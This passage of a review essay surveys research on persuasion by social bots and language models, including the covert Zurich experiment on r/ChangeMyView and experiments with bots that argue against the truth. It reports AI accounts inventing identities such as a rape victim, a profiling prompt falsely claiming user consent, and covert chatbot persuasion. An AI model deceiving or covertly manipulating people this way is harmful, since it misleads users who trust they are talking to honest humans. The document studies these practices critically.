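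The reported retweet counts are also inconsistent. A regression of this type reproduces the average of its outcome, so the printed shares and coefficients imply an average log retweet count of about 0.13 for bot tweets. If Ng and colleagues added one to each count before taking logarithms, as researchers often do to handle zeros, at least four in five bot tweets had no retweets. But their summary statistics give a median of three. Perhaps the two calculations used different sets of tweets.

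The finding that bots repost far more than humans would probably still hold after all these corrections. The percentages for engagement are much less reliable, and the one for authority is hardly usable.

### Famous names and borrowed anger

Research on an earlier set of bots suggests another reason why tweets that mention famous people might do badly. For *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) collected nearly 14 million tweets from May 2016 to March 2017, a period that included the US presidential election. The tweets linked to about 390,000 articles from 120 websites that fact-checkers considered unreliable. The accounts that looked most automated tended to mention users with large followings. One account tagged Donald Trump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false story about millions of illegal votes.

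Shao and colleagues think the operators hoped that famous users would pass the story on. Under Ng's rule, a tweet tagging Trump counts as an authority trigger, although its purpose may have been to get his attention rather than borrow his credibility. Most such tweets presumably get no response, which would produce a negative coefficient even if no reader distrusted authorities.

In a random sample of accounts that had shared at least one of the articles, Shao and colleagues classed 6% as bots, and these accounts posted 31% of the tweets. Among the most active sharers, 33% were bots. Bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. People retweeted articles from bots about as often as those from other people.

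Shao and colleagues conjecture that the early burst of bot tweets helps an article go viral by exposing many users to it. The burst might also make the article look popular, much as repetition in experiments raised estimates of how many people held an opinion. But a program that tweets everything a website publishes will always be among the first to share an article, whether or not its tweets affect the article's spread. The timing therefore shows only that bots could have started a cascade. To test whether they did, researchers would have to stop bots from sharing a randomly chosen set of articles and see whether those articles spread less.

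The best-known field study of bots and emotion is *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018). The researchers collected about 3.6 million tweets around the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017. Bots produced 23.6% of the posts and 38.8% of the replies. In the core of the network, the researchers identified two camps of about 6,300 users each, one for independence and one largely against it, and used software to score the sentiment of messages exchanged within each camp.

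Messages from bots to humans were negative on average in the pro-independence camp and positive in the other, and messages between humans had the same pattern. The bots mostly promoted what prominent people and news outlets had already written. When the researchers read 2,413 of the tweets themselves, they found that bots were mainly passing on news headlines. The emotion in the bots' messages therefore came largely from what others had written.

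Stella and colleagues argue that only bots used hashtags to link independence to negative words such as "fight", "shame" and "dictatorship". They are more cautious in the caption to their hashtag diagram, where they attribute one group of hashtags to bots alone and the others to both bots and humans. Police violence on the day of the vote also gave people reasons to be angry that had nothing to do with bots. The study shows that bots added to the angry material in circulation, but it did not measure whether anyone became angrier or changed their mind as a result.

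Heo (2025), in *Examining the Effects of Social Media Bots on Online Discussions*, looked for signs of an effect on people by testing whether emotion in bot tweets came before the same emotion in human tweets. Heo used tweets from 2009 to 2019 about genetically modified food and averaged the emotion scores by month. Disgust in bot tweets helped predict disgust in human tweets a month later, even after accounting for earlier human disgust. The test found no such link for fear or anger, but human anger did predict later bot anger.

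This test shows that one series tends to move before another, not that it causes the other to move. If bots picked up a food scandal faster than people did, the result would be the same. It is also unclear what kind of bots these were. GPT-4, the language model that Heo used to classify accounts, labelled about three quarters of them as bots, and most of the ten most common topics in the bots' tweets were versions of an advertisement for a healthy snack. The emotional differences between bot and human tweets were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, fear averaged 0.46 in bot tweets and 0.44 in human tweets.

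Whether emotional posts get more engagement seems to depend on the platform. *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media* reports that negative messages about vaccines drew more likes and shares on YouTube and Instagram, but that results for Twitter and Facebook were inconclusive. The 5% rise that Ng and colleagues found for bot tweets is consistent with these mixed results.

### From engagement to opinion

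Ng and colleagues use engagement as a proxy for persuasion, reasoning that a message has to engage people before it can persuade them. But a reader can believe a tweet without engaging with it, and some of the engagement may come from bots. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate bots from humans among those who responded. This could matter a great deal, because in data on the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026) found that only about 12% of interactions at the peak were between two accounts classed as human.

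Reviewers have sometimes drawn strong conclusions from this kind of evidence. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) states that Twitter bots "significantly influence political communication, public opinion, elections, and markets", and cites the Catalan referendum as an example of bots increasing polarisation. But Stella and colleagues' data on that referendum concern what people were exposed to. The review also attributes much of the spread of false news to people, because bots link equally to true and false stories from low-credibility sites, while people prefer the false ones.

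Studies that measure each person's exposure and opinions point to much smaller effects. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation whose accounts posed as Americans. People ran many of these accounts, so the study provides evidence about an influence operation more than about bots.

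In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed had about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average overstates the typical user's exposure, because 1% of respondents received 70% of the exposures and most received none in a given week. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's policy positions, polarisation or votes.

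A survey of this size could miss a small effect, and exposure was not randomly assigned. But a large effect was unlikely, because the posts went mostly to people who already supported the candidate that the operation favoured.

Vaccine bots also had trouble reaching people. The University of Sydney's *Influence of bots on spreading vaccine information* (2020) describes a study of over 53,000 randomly chosen active Twitter users in the United States from 2017 to 2019. Based on the accounts they followed, the median user could have seen 757 vaccine tweets in that time, none of them from bots.

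These studies measure direct exposure. A bot could still have an indirect effect if it persuades a few people who then persuade their friends. Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, explored this with a computer simulation of 144 users in a ring, each linked to their 12 nearest neighbours. Every user has three beliefs. When one user sends another a belief on which they differ, the chance that the receiver adopts it is

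1 − (number of beliefs on which they differ) ÷ 3.

Two friends who agree on two of three beliefs have a two-in-three chance of passing on the third, while friends who agree on nothing cannot influence each other. Keijzer and Mäs then added a bot that never changes its beliefs. No user holds one of those beliefs at the start, and they counted how many users ended up with it.

In the study, bots with more links and more frequent messages were less effective on average at spreading their belief. Giving a fairly quiet bot very many links instead of very few raised the share of all users who were its direct contacts and adopted its belief from 5% to 73%, but cut the share who adopted it without a direct link from 79% to 4%. The total fell from 84% to 77%. A pushy bot converts its contacts so thoroughly that they no longer have enough in common with their friends to influence them, while a quieter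 bot's contacts change slowly and stay similar enough to their friends to pass the belief on.

The simulation shows that limited contact with people does not prove limited influence, but we can't use it to estimate how much influence real bots had. The simulated users never encounter a rival campaign or a fact-check, and they accept a false belief as readily as a true one, which is why even the least successful bots in this comparison convinced most of the population. Cues also play no part, since similarity alone determines who believes whom.

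Bots might also affect people without persuading them. Li and colleagues followed the retweet networks of people at the centre of the Black Lives Matter protests from the peak in June 2020 to September, measuring how closely people's contacts were connected to one another. Where those contacts had interacted more with bots during the peak, the human connections became sparser afterwards than where they had interacted less, especially among supporters of the movement. Li and colleagues suggest that bots may weaken activism more by dissolving ties between activists than by changing beliefs. However, they did not test whether beliefs changed, and the groups that attracted the most bots may have formed around a passing burst of attention and would have drifted apart anyway.

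## What language models write when asked to persuade

The easiest part of the transfer question is whether the cues appear at all in messages written by language models. Answering it requires messages from agents that were trying to persuade real people, and those who run influence operations rarely publish theirs. One large archive comes from an experiment on Reddit users who had not agreed to take part.

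### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, and had language models write all of the accounts' comments. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The researchers, who have remained anonymous, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

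Software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic.** The models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised.** Another model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The writing models received these guesses along with the post.
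- **Community-aligned.** A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reply, after further training on comments that had won deltas in the past.

GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies in the generic and personalised conditions. The system produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and a judge model picked one through a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winning reply, typically after about 15 minutes.

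The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

Guessing the author's traits made almost no difference, but with about 160 posts per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The model trained on successful human comments did worst of the three.

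The comparison with humans is weaker than the comparisons between conditions, because the random assignment covered only the models, while the human figure comes from people who chose which posts to answer. The researchers adjusted for how quickly a comment appeared and still found a large gap. Another concern is that more than half the posts disappeared after the accounts had commented, and the comments may have influenced which ones did. But if the three conditions were about equal in size, the rates imply roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the missing posts had produced a delta, that would be 6.6% of all 1,061 posts, about twice the human rate.

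Simon Willison, a software developer, raised a different objection in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). The accounts could invent life stories, which honest human debaters could not do. The gap between them might therefore come from lying about oneself, which would help a human writer too.

### Objections and withdrawal

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators made it public on 26 April in a post preserved as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). The experiment's accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI and that the system had profiled members from their posting histories. They also complained that the university's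 ethics commission had approved a plan for arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting it.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the study was too important not to do. They argued that disclosure would have made it unfeasible, and said they had checked each comment for harmful content. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone. That kind of test cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind, which is presumably why the Zurich researchers wanted to run theirs live.

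Outside researchers mostly sided with the moderators. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people.

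According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers' prompt for guessing users' personal traits falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher and initially argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but the researchers then decided not to publish. The persuasion results are therefore available only in the extended abstract.

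### Cues in the archived comments

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the accounts' comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them, with a median length of 226 words. They come from 1,515 threads, about three times as many as the delta rates cover. The archive does not record which model or condition produced each comment.

The table gives the main labels, with the rule for each. A comment could receive several labels.

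| Label | What the comment has to do | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| External authority | Refer to a study, law, report or other outside source | 74.8% |
| Experiential authority | Claim first-hand personal experience | 64.7% |
| Authority from social expectations | Appeal to what the public believes or expects | 15.5% |
| Authority from credentials | Refer to formal education, training or professional expertise | 3.9% |
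| Availability | Use a vivid, emotional or recent case to imply that something is common or likely | 43.8% |
| Confirmation bias | Suppress or dismiss evidence against its own position | 24.4% |
| Affect | Put an emotional response in place of reasoning | 19.8% |

By this count, the agents cited sources and told stories far more often than they claimed qualifications. The nurse's reply to Dana does all three, but a typical comment would have included the toxicology journal and the daughter's headaches without mentioning the nursing career.

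Fake expertise may have been more common than the 3.9% figure for credentials, because claims of personal experience can also imply expertise. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have "seen firsthand" the harm it described. Readers would probably take this personal experience as professional knowledge too. In a separate count, Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of comments claimed some demographic, professional or experiential identity in the first person.

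The external authority label applies to any comment that refers to a source, whether or not the source exists or supports the claim, so a real safety report and an invented toxicology study would count equally.

The rules for availability and affect are strict. Mentioning the daughter's headaches would count as availability only if the nurse used them to suggest that many people were ill. Emotional language that accompanies a sound argument does not count as affect, so a comment could be full of grief or anger and still not be among the 19.8%.

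Confirmation bias ranks fifth of eight in Jaidka and Ahmed's table, although they name it first among the especially common biases in their abstract and repeat the point in their conclusion. Availability is first, followed by representativeness (judging likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype, 40.5%), attribute substitution (40.4%) and overconfidence in a coherent story (27.2%). They count attribute substitution separately, although Kahneman uses the term for heuristics in general. Many of the comments were probably one-sided, but the rule for confirmation bias excludes arguments that merely leave out the other side. In any case, the label describes a flaw in the comment's reasoning and doesn't measure whether the comment appealed to the reader's existing beliefs, which a persuader would want to exploit.

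### A language model as annotator

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned all the labels. It read each comment separately and marked the words that justified each label. To check the bias labels, two people reviewed about 400 of the model's decisions, 50 for each bias. They found that the model sometimes labelled a comment as biased for describing someone else's bias, marked the wrong passage, or treated a hedged claim as overconfident.

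Jaidka and Ahmed rewrote the instructions and had the two people check the model again on the same sample. This time, one person judged 94.7% of the model's labels correct and the other judged 96.0% correct. Because mistakes on these same comments had shaped the new instructions, Jaidka and Ahmed describe the figures as an upper bound on accuracy for other comments.

The upper bound may be too high. The reviewers judged labels that the model had already assigned, and people can easily accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves. Based on the detailed figures, one reviewer appears to have rejected 21 labels and the other 16, with only two rejected by both. If a label counts as wrong when either reviewer rejected it, the error rate is about 9%, compared with the 4–5% that each found alone.

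Agreement was lowest for affect, where one reviewer rejected seven of 49 decisions. Jaidka and Ahmed explain that most comments were highly emotional and that people were more willing than the model to call this bias. Human annotators would therefore probably have put affect above 19.8%.

The authority labels were checked less. Jaidka and Ahmed rely on an earlier validation of the same scheme in Churina and Jaidka's *Incivility and Rigidity* (2024). But that study's instructions to annotators listed only three kinds of authority claim: forum rules, outside sources and social expectations. They left out personal experience and credentials, so the validation gives little support to the 64.7% and 3.9% figures.

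### The same names for different things

These percentages can't be compared with the ones for scripted bots, because the two studies' rules for counting authority, availability and affect are too different.

| Cue | Scripted bots on Twitter (Ng and colleagues) | Agents on Reddit (Jaidka and Ahmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The tweet names a listed public figure or a doctor's title, or its author is such a person | The comment cites a source, an experience, a qualification, an institution, a forum rule or a social norm |
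| Availability | The account reposts the same tweet at least three times | A vivid case implies that something is common |
| Affect | The tweet has at least three emotion words or one media item | Emotion replaces reasoning |
| Illusory truth | The account posts at least three near-identical tweets | No rule |

Availability appeared in 62% of bot tweets and 44% of the Reddit comments, but these rates don't show that agents use the cue less, because the coding rules differ. The Twitter rule is based on an account's reposting, and the Reddit rule on how a comment argues. A bot that reposted one dull sentence about the town's water forty times would meet only the Twitter rule. If the nurse told Dana that her daughter's case was typical of the whole town, she would meet only the Reddit rule.

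The two shares for affect (22% and 20%) are close but also hard to compare, because the criteria differed. A single photograph could qualify a tweet, whereas a Reddit comment had to use emotion instead of an argument. For authority, the Twitter list missed vague appeals to experts, which could count as external sources on Reddit.

The Reddit annotator read one comment at a time, so it could not detect repetition across comments. Li, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *Are you in a Masquerade?*, came closer to measuring such repetition on Chirper, a network resembling Twitter where language models run every account. They converted posts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and calculated how similar each account's posts were to one another, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity was 0.45 for the model-run accounts, 0.32 for human accounts on Twitter and 0.31 for older Twitter bots.

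A likely reason is that each Chirper account has a written personality to act out. 58% of the accounts' posts shared at least one keyword with the account's self-description, compared with 10% for humans. An agent with an assigned character may keep returning to the same theme in different words, which a search for near-identical posts would miss. The accounts ran on ChatGPT in 2023 and were not trying to persuade anybody, so newer agents with a political purpose could behave differently.

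### How unusual were the agents?

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the agents "inverted the typical distribution on every dimension" compared with human commenters on the same forum. They took their description of human writing from Churina and Jaidka and from *Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024), which used older threads and different methods. They did not label any human comments from the threads in their own archive.

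The figures from Verma and colleagues don't provide a human equivalent for the 74.8% and 64.7%. They took phrases that express agreement, disagreement or authority on Wikipedia's discussion pages and looked for the same phrases in arguments from Reddit. Human arguments had 12 matches each for agreement and disagreement, and ten each for authority from experience, outside sources and forum rules. Jaidka and Ahmed read this as an even balance between the types, but counts of matching phrases don't show what share of human comments cites a source or tells a personal story.

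*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compares replies from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with the most upvoted human comments on 40 Reddit posts asking for advice or information. Each simulated conversation with a model opened with a question based on one of the posts. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. The models also cited evidence more often, by 11 percentage points. The human comments more often used negative emotion (by 10 points) and testimony from non-experts (by 8 points).

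The comparison includes only 372 human comments, all of them popular, and these may differ from ordinary ones. One of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also did the labelling. Still, the gap in appeals to logic is large enough that labelling errors probably don't explain all of it.

Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that humans persuade more through the peripheral route and language models more through the central route. This suggestion goes beyond what they measured, because a list of reasons can also work as a peripheral cue, persuading readers who don't weigh the reasons themselves.

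### Instructions change the cues

In these conversations, models told personal stories less often than people did, whereas the Zurich agents claimed personal experience in nearly two thirds of their comments. The two studies use different labels, but the models' instructions probably explain part of such a wide gap. Willison quotes a planned prompt from the Zurich experiment that let the model "make up a persona" and share past experiences. The prompt listed logic, evidence, emotional appeals and personal stories as possible strategies, but prohibited lies about facts and real events. Much of what Jaidka and Ahmed counted may therefore result from the model following its instructions.

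The same prompt makes another of their claims harder to accept. They say the archive shows how models behave with few ethical constraints, because some agents were told to disregard ethics while persuading. But the wording that 404 Media published comes from the prompt for profiling users. The planned writing prompt did forbid lying, though it oddly allowed an invented life story, which is also a lie.

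Each posted comment also had to win a tournament against 15 others, judged by a model, so the archive reflects the model's selections as well as how the comments were written. If the model tended to choose comments with citations, appeals to external authority would be more common among the winners than among the drafts. Comparing the winners with the discarded drafts would show whether this happened, but the public archive contains only what the accounts posted.

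*Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) examined arguments that 12 models wrote on topics such as abortion and the death penalty, under instructions to argue either rationally or emotionally. Four researchers read 517 of the responses and looked for six well-known principles of influence, counting a principle when at least three of them saw it. Social proof, or pointing out that many others agree, appeared in 59% of responses, and authority in 45.6%.

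The 45.6% figure for authority combines responses to rational and emotional instructions. The paper's remark that most models rarely used authority applies only to emotional instructions, so the two need not conflict. For example, if the responses were split equally between the two kinds and authority appeared in 80% of the rational ones and 11% of the emotional ones, the overall figure would be about 45.6%. A single percentage for how often language models appeal to authority therefore means little without the prompt, because an operator can ask for an authority such as a nurse or a toxicology journal.

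When models were asked simply for arguments, with no mention of reason or emotion, their responses had the fewest emotional words overall but, for most models, the most words associated with anger. The software counted words without regard to context, so some of the anger may come from the topics.

*When Agents Persuade* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 3 differed significantly in their use of name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear.

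Verma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a Reddit post with relevant evidence and asked for a counter-argument. When they also asked for a style heavy on facts or one full of questions, its counter-argument shared about half as much wording with a human-written reply (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.33). They interpret this as a trade-off between style and specific content, though shared wording is only a rough measure of how well an argument uses evidence.

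Verma and colleagues also asked 1,879 people to rank the arguments, and human-written ones ranked above AI-written ones. They report that readers preferred the questioning style to the factual one, but their printed averages for GPT-3.5 suggest the reverse, at 2.93 for questions and 2.56 for facts, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from its ranking below human writers.

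The authority labels in these studies don't cover tone. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models wrote longer, more complex messages than people paid to persuade, with more conviction and less hedging. Confident, detailed writing may make an author seem knowledgeable without any title or citation, much as strong arguments made the speaker in the Missouri experiment seem better qualified. If so, counts of authority claims understate how much authority the text conveys.

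Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with a given cue won more deltas, and the archive would be poorly suited to such a test. The planned prompt told the model to adapt its strategy to the tone of the other person's opinion, so personal stories may have gone mainly to people who had told their own. Those people might have been easier or harder to persuade whatever the reply contained. Separating the effect of a story from these differences would require randomly assigning who received one.

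## Experiments that vary authority, repetition or emotion in AI-written messages

The Reddit archive shows that language models use these cues, but not whether the cues work. Many experiments have tested whether AI-written messages persuade people, but few have varied a single cue.

Two experiments that varied authority in AI-written messages found no effect on people. One that varied emotional tone found either no effect or a very small one. In another experiment, groups of bots that contradicted the truth made readers worse at telling real news from fake, but the cause may have been the bots' arguments rather than their number. No experiment seems to have tested whether people believe an AI-written claim more after seeing it several times.

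### Expert labels and an authoritative manner

Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes a survey experiment that resembles Hovland and Weiss's. Over 1,500 Americans saw messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some labels attributed a message to an AI system and others to a human expert. The messages shifted views by almost 10 percentage points. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not change how persuasive the messages were.

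This result is slightly surprising if the elaboration likelihood model is right, because few people have a personal stake in student athletes' pay and an expert's name should therefore have helped. Perhaps people read more attentively in a survey than they would in a feed. Or perhaps a well-argued message already makes its author seem knowledgeable, so a label adds little. In the Missouri experiment, strong arguments made the speaker seem more knowledgeable.

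Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, varied a chatbot's manner instead of its credentials. 360 people from the EU and the UK each chatted for three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give. The chatbot's eight versions covered every combination of authoritative or submissive, emotional or rational, and optimistic or pessimistic.

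The authoritative versions had instructions to make statements, cite data, avoid questions and say "we" instead of "I". The submissive versions had instructions to sound apologetic and hesitant, ask questions and say "I". All eight could invent realistic data and stories.

The table gives each trait's effect on donations as epsilon-squared, which is roughly the share (from 0 to 1) of the variation in donations that the trait explains. The recognition figures come from a separate group of 193 people, who had a similar chat and then tried to identify the traits.

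| Trait | People who recognised it | Effect on donations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative or submissive | 59% | 0.0005 | above 0.1 |
| Emotional or rational | 74% | 0.006 | above 0.1 |
| Optimistic or pessimistic | 89% | 0.01 | 0.05 |

An authoritative manner had no detectable effect on donations, but the experiment was a weak test of authority because many participants may not have noticed the manner. When the chatbot was supposed to be optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter of people recognised it as submissive. Genç and colleagues suggest that an optimistic tone conveys confidence whatever else the chatbot is told to do. When they counted types of words in 800 sample replies, the only reliable difference between the authoritative and submissive versions was how often the chatbot used words like "I" and "me".

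The study was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. With 180 people in each group, a comparison like this has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would probably go undetected, but could still be useful to someone sending millions of messages.

A bigger gap is that these experiments test the kinds of authority that agents seem to use least, or whose use nobody has counted. The agents on Reddit rarely claimed formal qualifications, but they often cited outside sources or claimed first-hand experience. No published experiment on people seems to have added a citation or an invented life story to an otherwise identical AI-written message. In the water story, there is some evidence that the nurse's job title would matter little, but no direct evidence about the effect of mentioning the daughter's headaches or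 the toxicology journal.

The most suggestive figure on cited sources is correlational. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examined debates between people and language models. People changed their stance 83% of the time when the model encouraged them to consider real organisations or sources, compared with 50% when it appealed to logic. But the analysis covered only participants who changed their minds, which inflates both figures. The model also chose when to mention a source, and may have done so with people who were already wavering or on topics where good sources exist.

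### Emotional tone

The charity experiment varied emotion in two ways. Emotional versions of the chatbot told personal stories full of grief or joy, while rational versions used statistics and research. Separately, pessimistic versions focused on loss and death, and optimistic ones on success.

The chatbot raised about as much money with stories and grief as it did with statistics. Participants recognised whether it was emotional or rational more often than they recognised its authority, so this null result is somewhat more informative than the result for authority. But the two styles were harder to tell apart when the chatbot was pessimistic. Fewer than half of participants recognised the pessimistic, rational version as rational, perhaps because a list of deaths sounds emotional even when it consists of numbers.

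Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than optimistic ones, with a p-value right at the usual threshold. There are good reasons to be cautious about this. Genç and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They also tested three traits, and if none of them had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

Genç and colleagues warn that chatbots could use pessimistic language to put people in a negative state that makes them more compliant, but their data give this explanation little support. Participants who reported feeling better after the chat gave more, about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. Participants also trusted pessimistic chatbots less, and lower trust went with smaller donations. These are only correlations, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if bad moods caused the extra donations.

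Charitable giving is also an indirect test of whether emotion makes a false claim believable. Donors can be moved by an animal's suffering without accepting any new factual claim, and if they feel sad, giving may be a reasonable response. To persuade Dana, by contrast, a frightening story about headaches would have to change how likely she thinks it is that the disinfectant causes them.

An experiment on conspiracy beliefs comes closer to isolating the effect of emotion, although it did not vary emotion directly. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories under several sets of instructions. Belief fell by 3.8 points on average when the system had to persuade without using facts, and by 11.6 points when it could give facts and counterarguments but was not explicitly told to persuade. A model that can't use facts can still use emotion, flattery,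 questions and moral appeals, so 3.8 points is a rough upper limit on the effect of emotion alone in those conversations. Some of that drop could be ordinary drift between two measurements.

This doesn't rule out a larger role for emotion elsewhere. The system argued against beliefs people already held, whereas an influence operation often tries to create a new worry, and it may be easier to frighten people than to reassure them. Emotion could also make facts more effective even if it has little effect alone, but a condition without facts can't test that.

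*Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots* (Oda, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2025) describes planned field experiments comparing emotional, rational and random strategies on Reddit, Wikipedia and DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for schools. Either a human account or a clearly labelled bot would deliver each message, and the outcomes would include donations and later activity. This design would separate the effect of the emotional strategy from that of the account type, in settings where people can ignore the messages. However, the findings about bots would apply to ones that disclose what they are, unlike an influence operation's accounts.

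### Bots that agree with one another

Weaver and colleagues found that people can mistake one person's repeated opinion for a popular one. An operator with a language model can also have several accounts make the same case in different words.

Lu, Lim and Yin (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, tested whether LLM-driven accounts mislead people about the news. They showed 176 Americans real and fake political stories with comments underneath. Participants judged whether each story was real and how likely they would be to share it. They believed the comments came from people who had already reviewed the story.

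Lu and colleagues preregistered the experiment, meaning that they committed to a plan before collecting data. They assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- **Control.** Three comments written by people.
- **Contrary comments.** The same kind of human comments, plus three from GPT-4o bots arguing against the truth. If the story was fake, the bots said it was real, and the reverse.
- **Contrary replies.** Three human comments, each with a bot's reply that argued against the truth.

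Both kinds of bot made people less accurate, with effects of d = 0.24 for comments and d = 0.26 for replies (d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). In a pilot study, people had judged most of the stories correctly 50% to 70% of the time. At that accuracy, the effects amount to roughly 12 or 13 fewer correct answers per hundred.

Lu and colleagues also measured truth discernment, which is

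share of real stories judged real − share of fake stories judged real.

Someone who accepts seven in ten real stories and four in ten fake ones has a discernment score of 0.3, and someone who believes everything scores zero. Discernment fell by 0.61 standard deviations with contrary comments and by 0.73 with contrary replies. These figures look much larger than those for accuracy mainly because they compare people rather than single answers. Single answers vary a lot by chance, and averaging each person's answers removes much of that variation.

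The bots also made people less willing to share real news, especially when the bots posted their own comments rather than replies (d = 0.44 versus 0.19). They did not make people more willing to share fake news, possibly because a dispute in the comments puts people off sharing anything. That reluctance could offset the effect of the bots' support for a fake story. The sharing results are less reliable than those for discernment, because the statistical test treated each answer as independent even though every participant gave several. This is most important for the effect of replies, which was only just significant.

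This is the clearest positive result for a cue in messages written by language models. But the experiment changed more than the number of accounts that seemed to agree. Participants in the bot conditions read twice as many messages as the control group, and the extra messages contained arguments. A reader might have accepted a false story because several accounts agreed or because one bot's argument was convincing. To isolate the cause, the experiment would need one condition in which a single account made all three arguments and another with three extra comments from people.

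The experiment also had no scripted bots for comparison. Three template messages saying "This is real, share it!" might have done as well as GPT-4o's replies, or much worse. So the experiment shows that model-written comments can mislead readers, but not what the language model added.

The bots did most of their damage on stories that went against a participant's political leanings. Participants may have been glad of a reason to reject true stories they didn't like. But the bots also defended fake stories, and a participant who believed an unwelcome fake story would have been going against their own side. The accuracy and discernment scores combine real and fake stories, so they cannot show whether participants more often rejected unwelcome true stories or believed unwelcome fake ones.

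One bot can have a substantial effect without any apparent support. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how strongly they believed a political statement, read three responses, and could then change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants, while in the other group one of the three came from a GPT-4o-mini bot that argued for the correct answer.

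On a five-point scale, ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the bot and 0.10 without it, a difference of about half a standard deviation. (The paper's table of averages swaps the two groups' labels.) Both groups read the same number of responses, so the number of messages can't explain the difference.

However, the bot differed from the other participants in several ways. It had the right answer, drew on a library of over 70,000 news articles, and adapted its sources and style to each reader's predicted preferences. Readers may have been persuaded by the authority of a familiar news outlet or by the information alone. Proma and colleagues were also correcting false beliefs. Their result suggests that a bot making false claims might do well, but this would need a separate test because such claims are sometimes harder to defend.

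### Repetition over eight weeks

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest experiment on repeated AI persuasion. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the first, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. In the second, people used an ordinary chatbot. In the third, they used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with an AI system that openly tried to change their mind.

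The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because participants have to talk to the chatbot, which people can decline to do in ordinary life.

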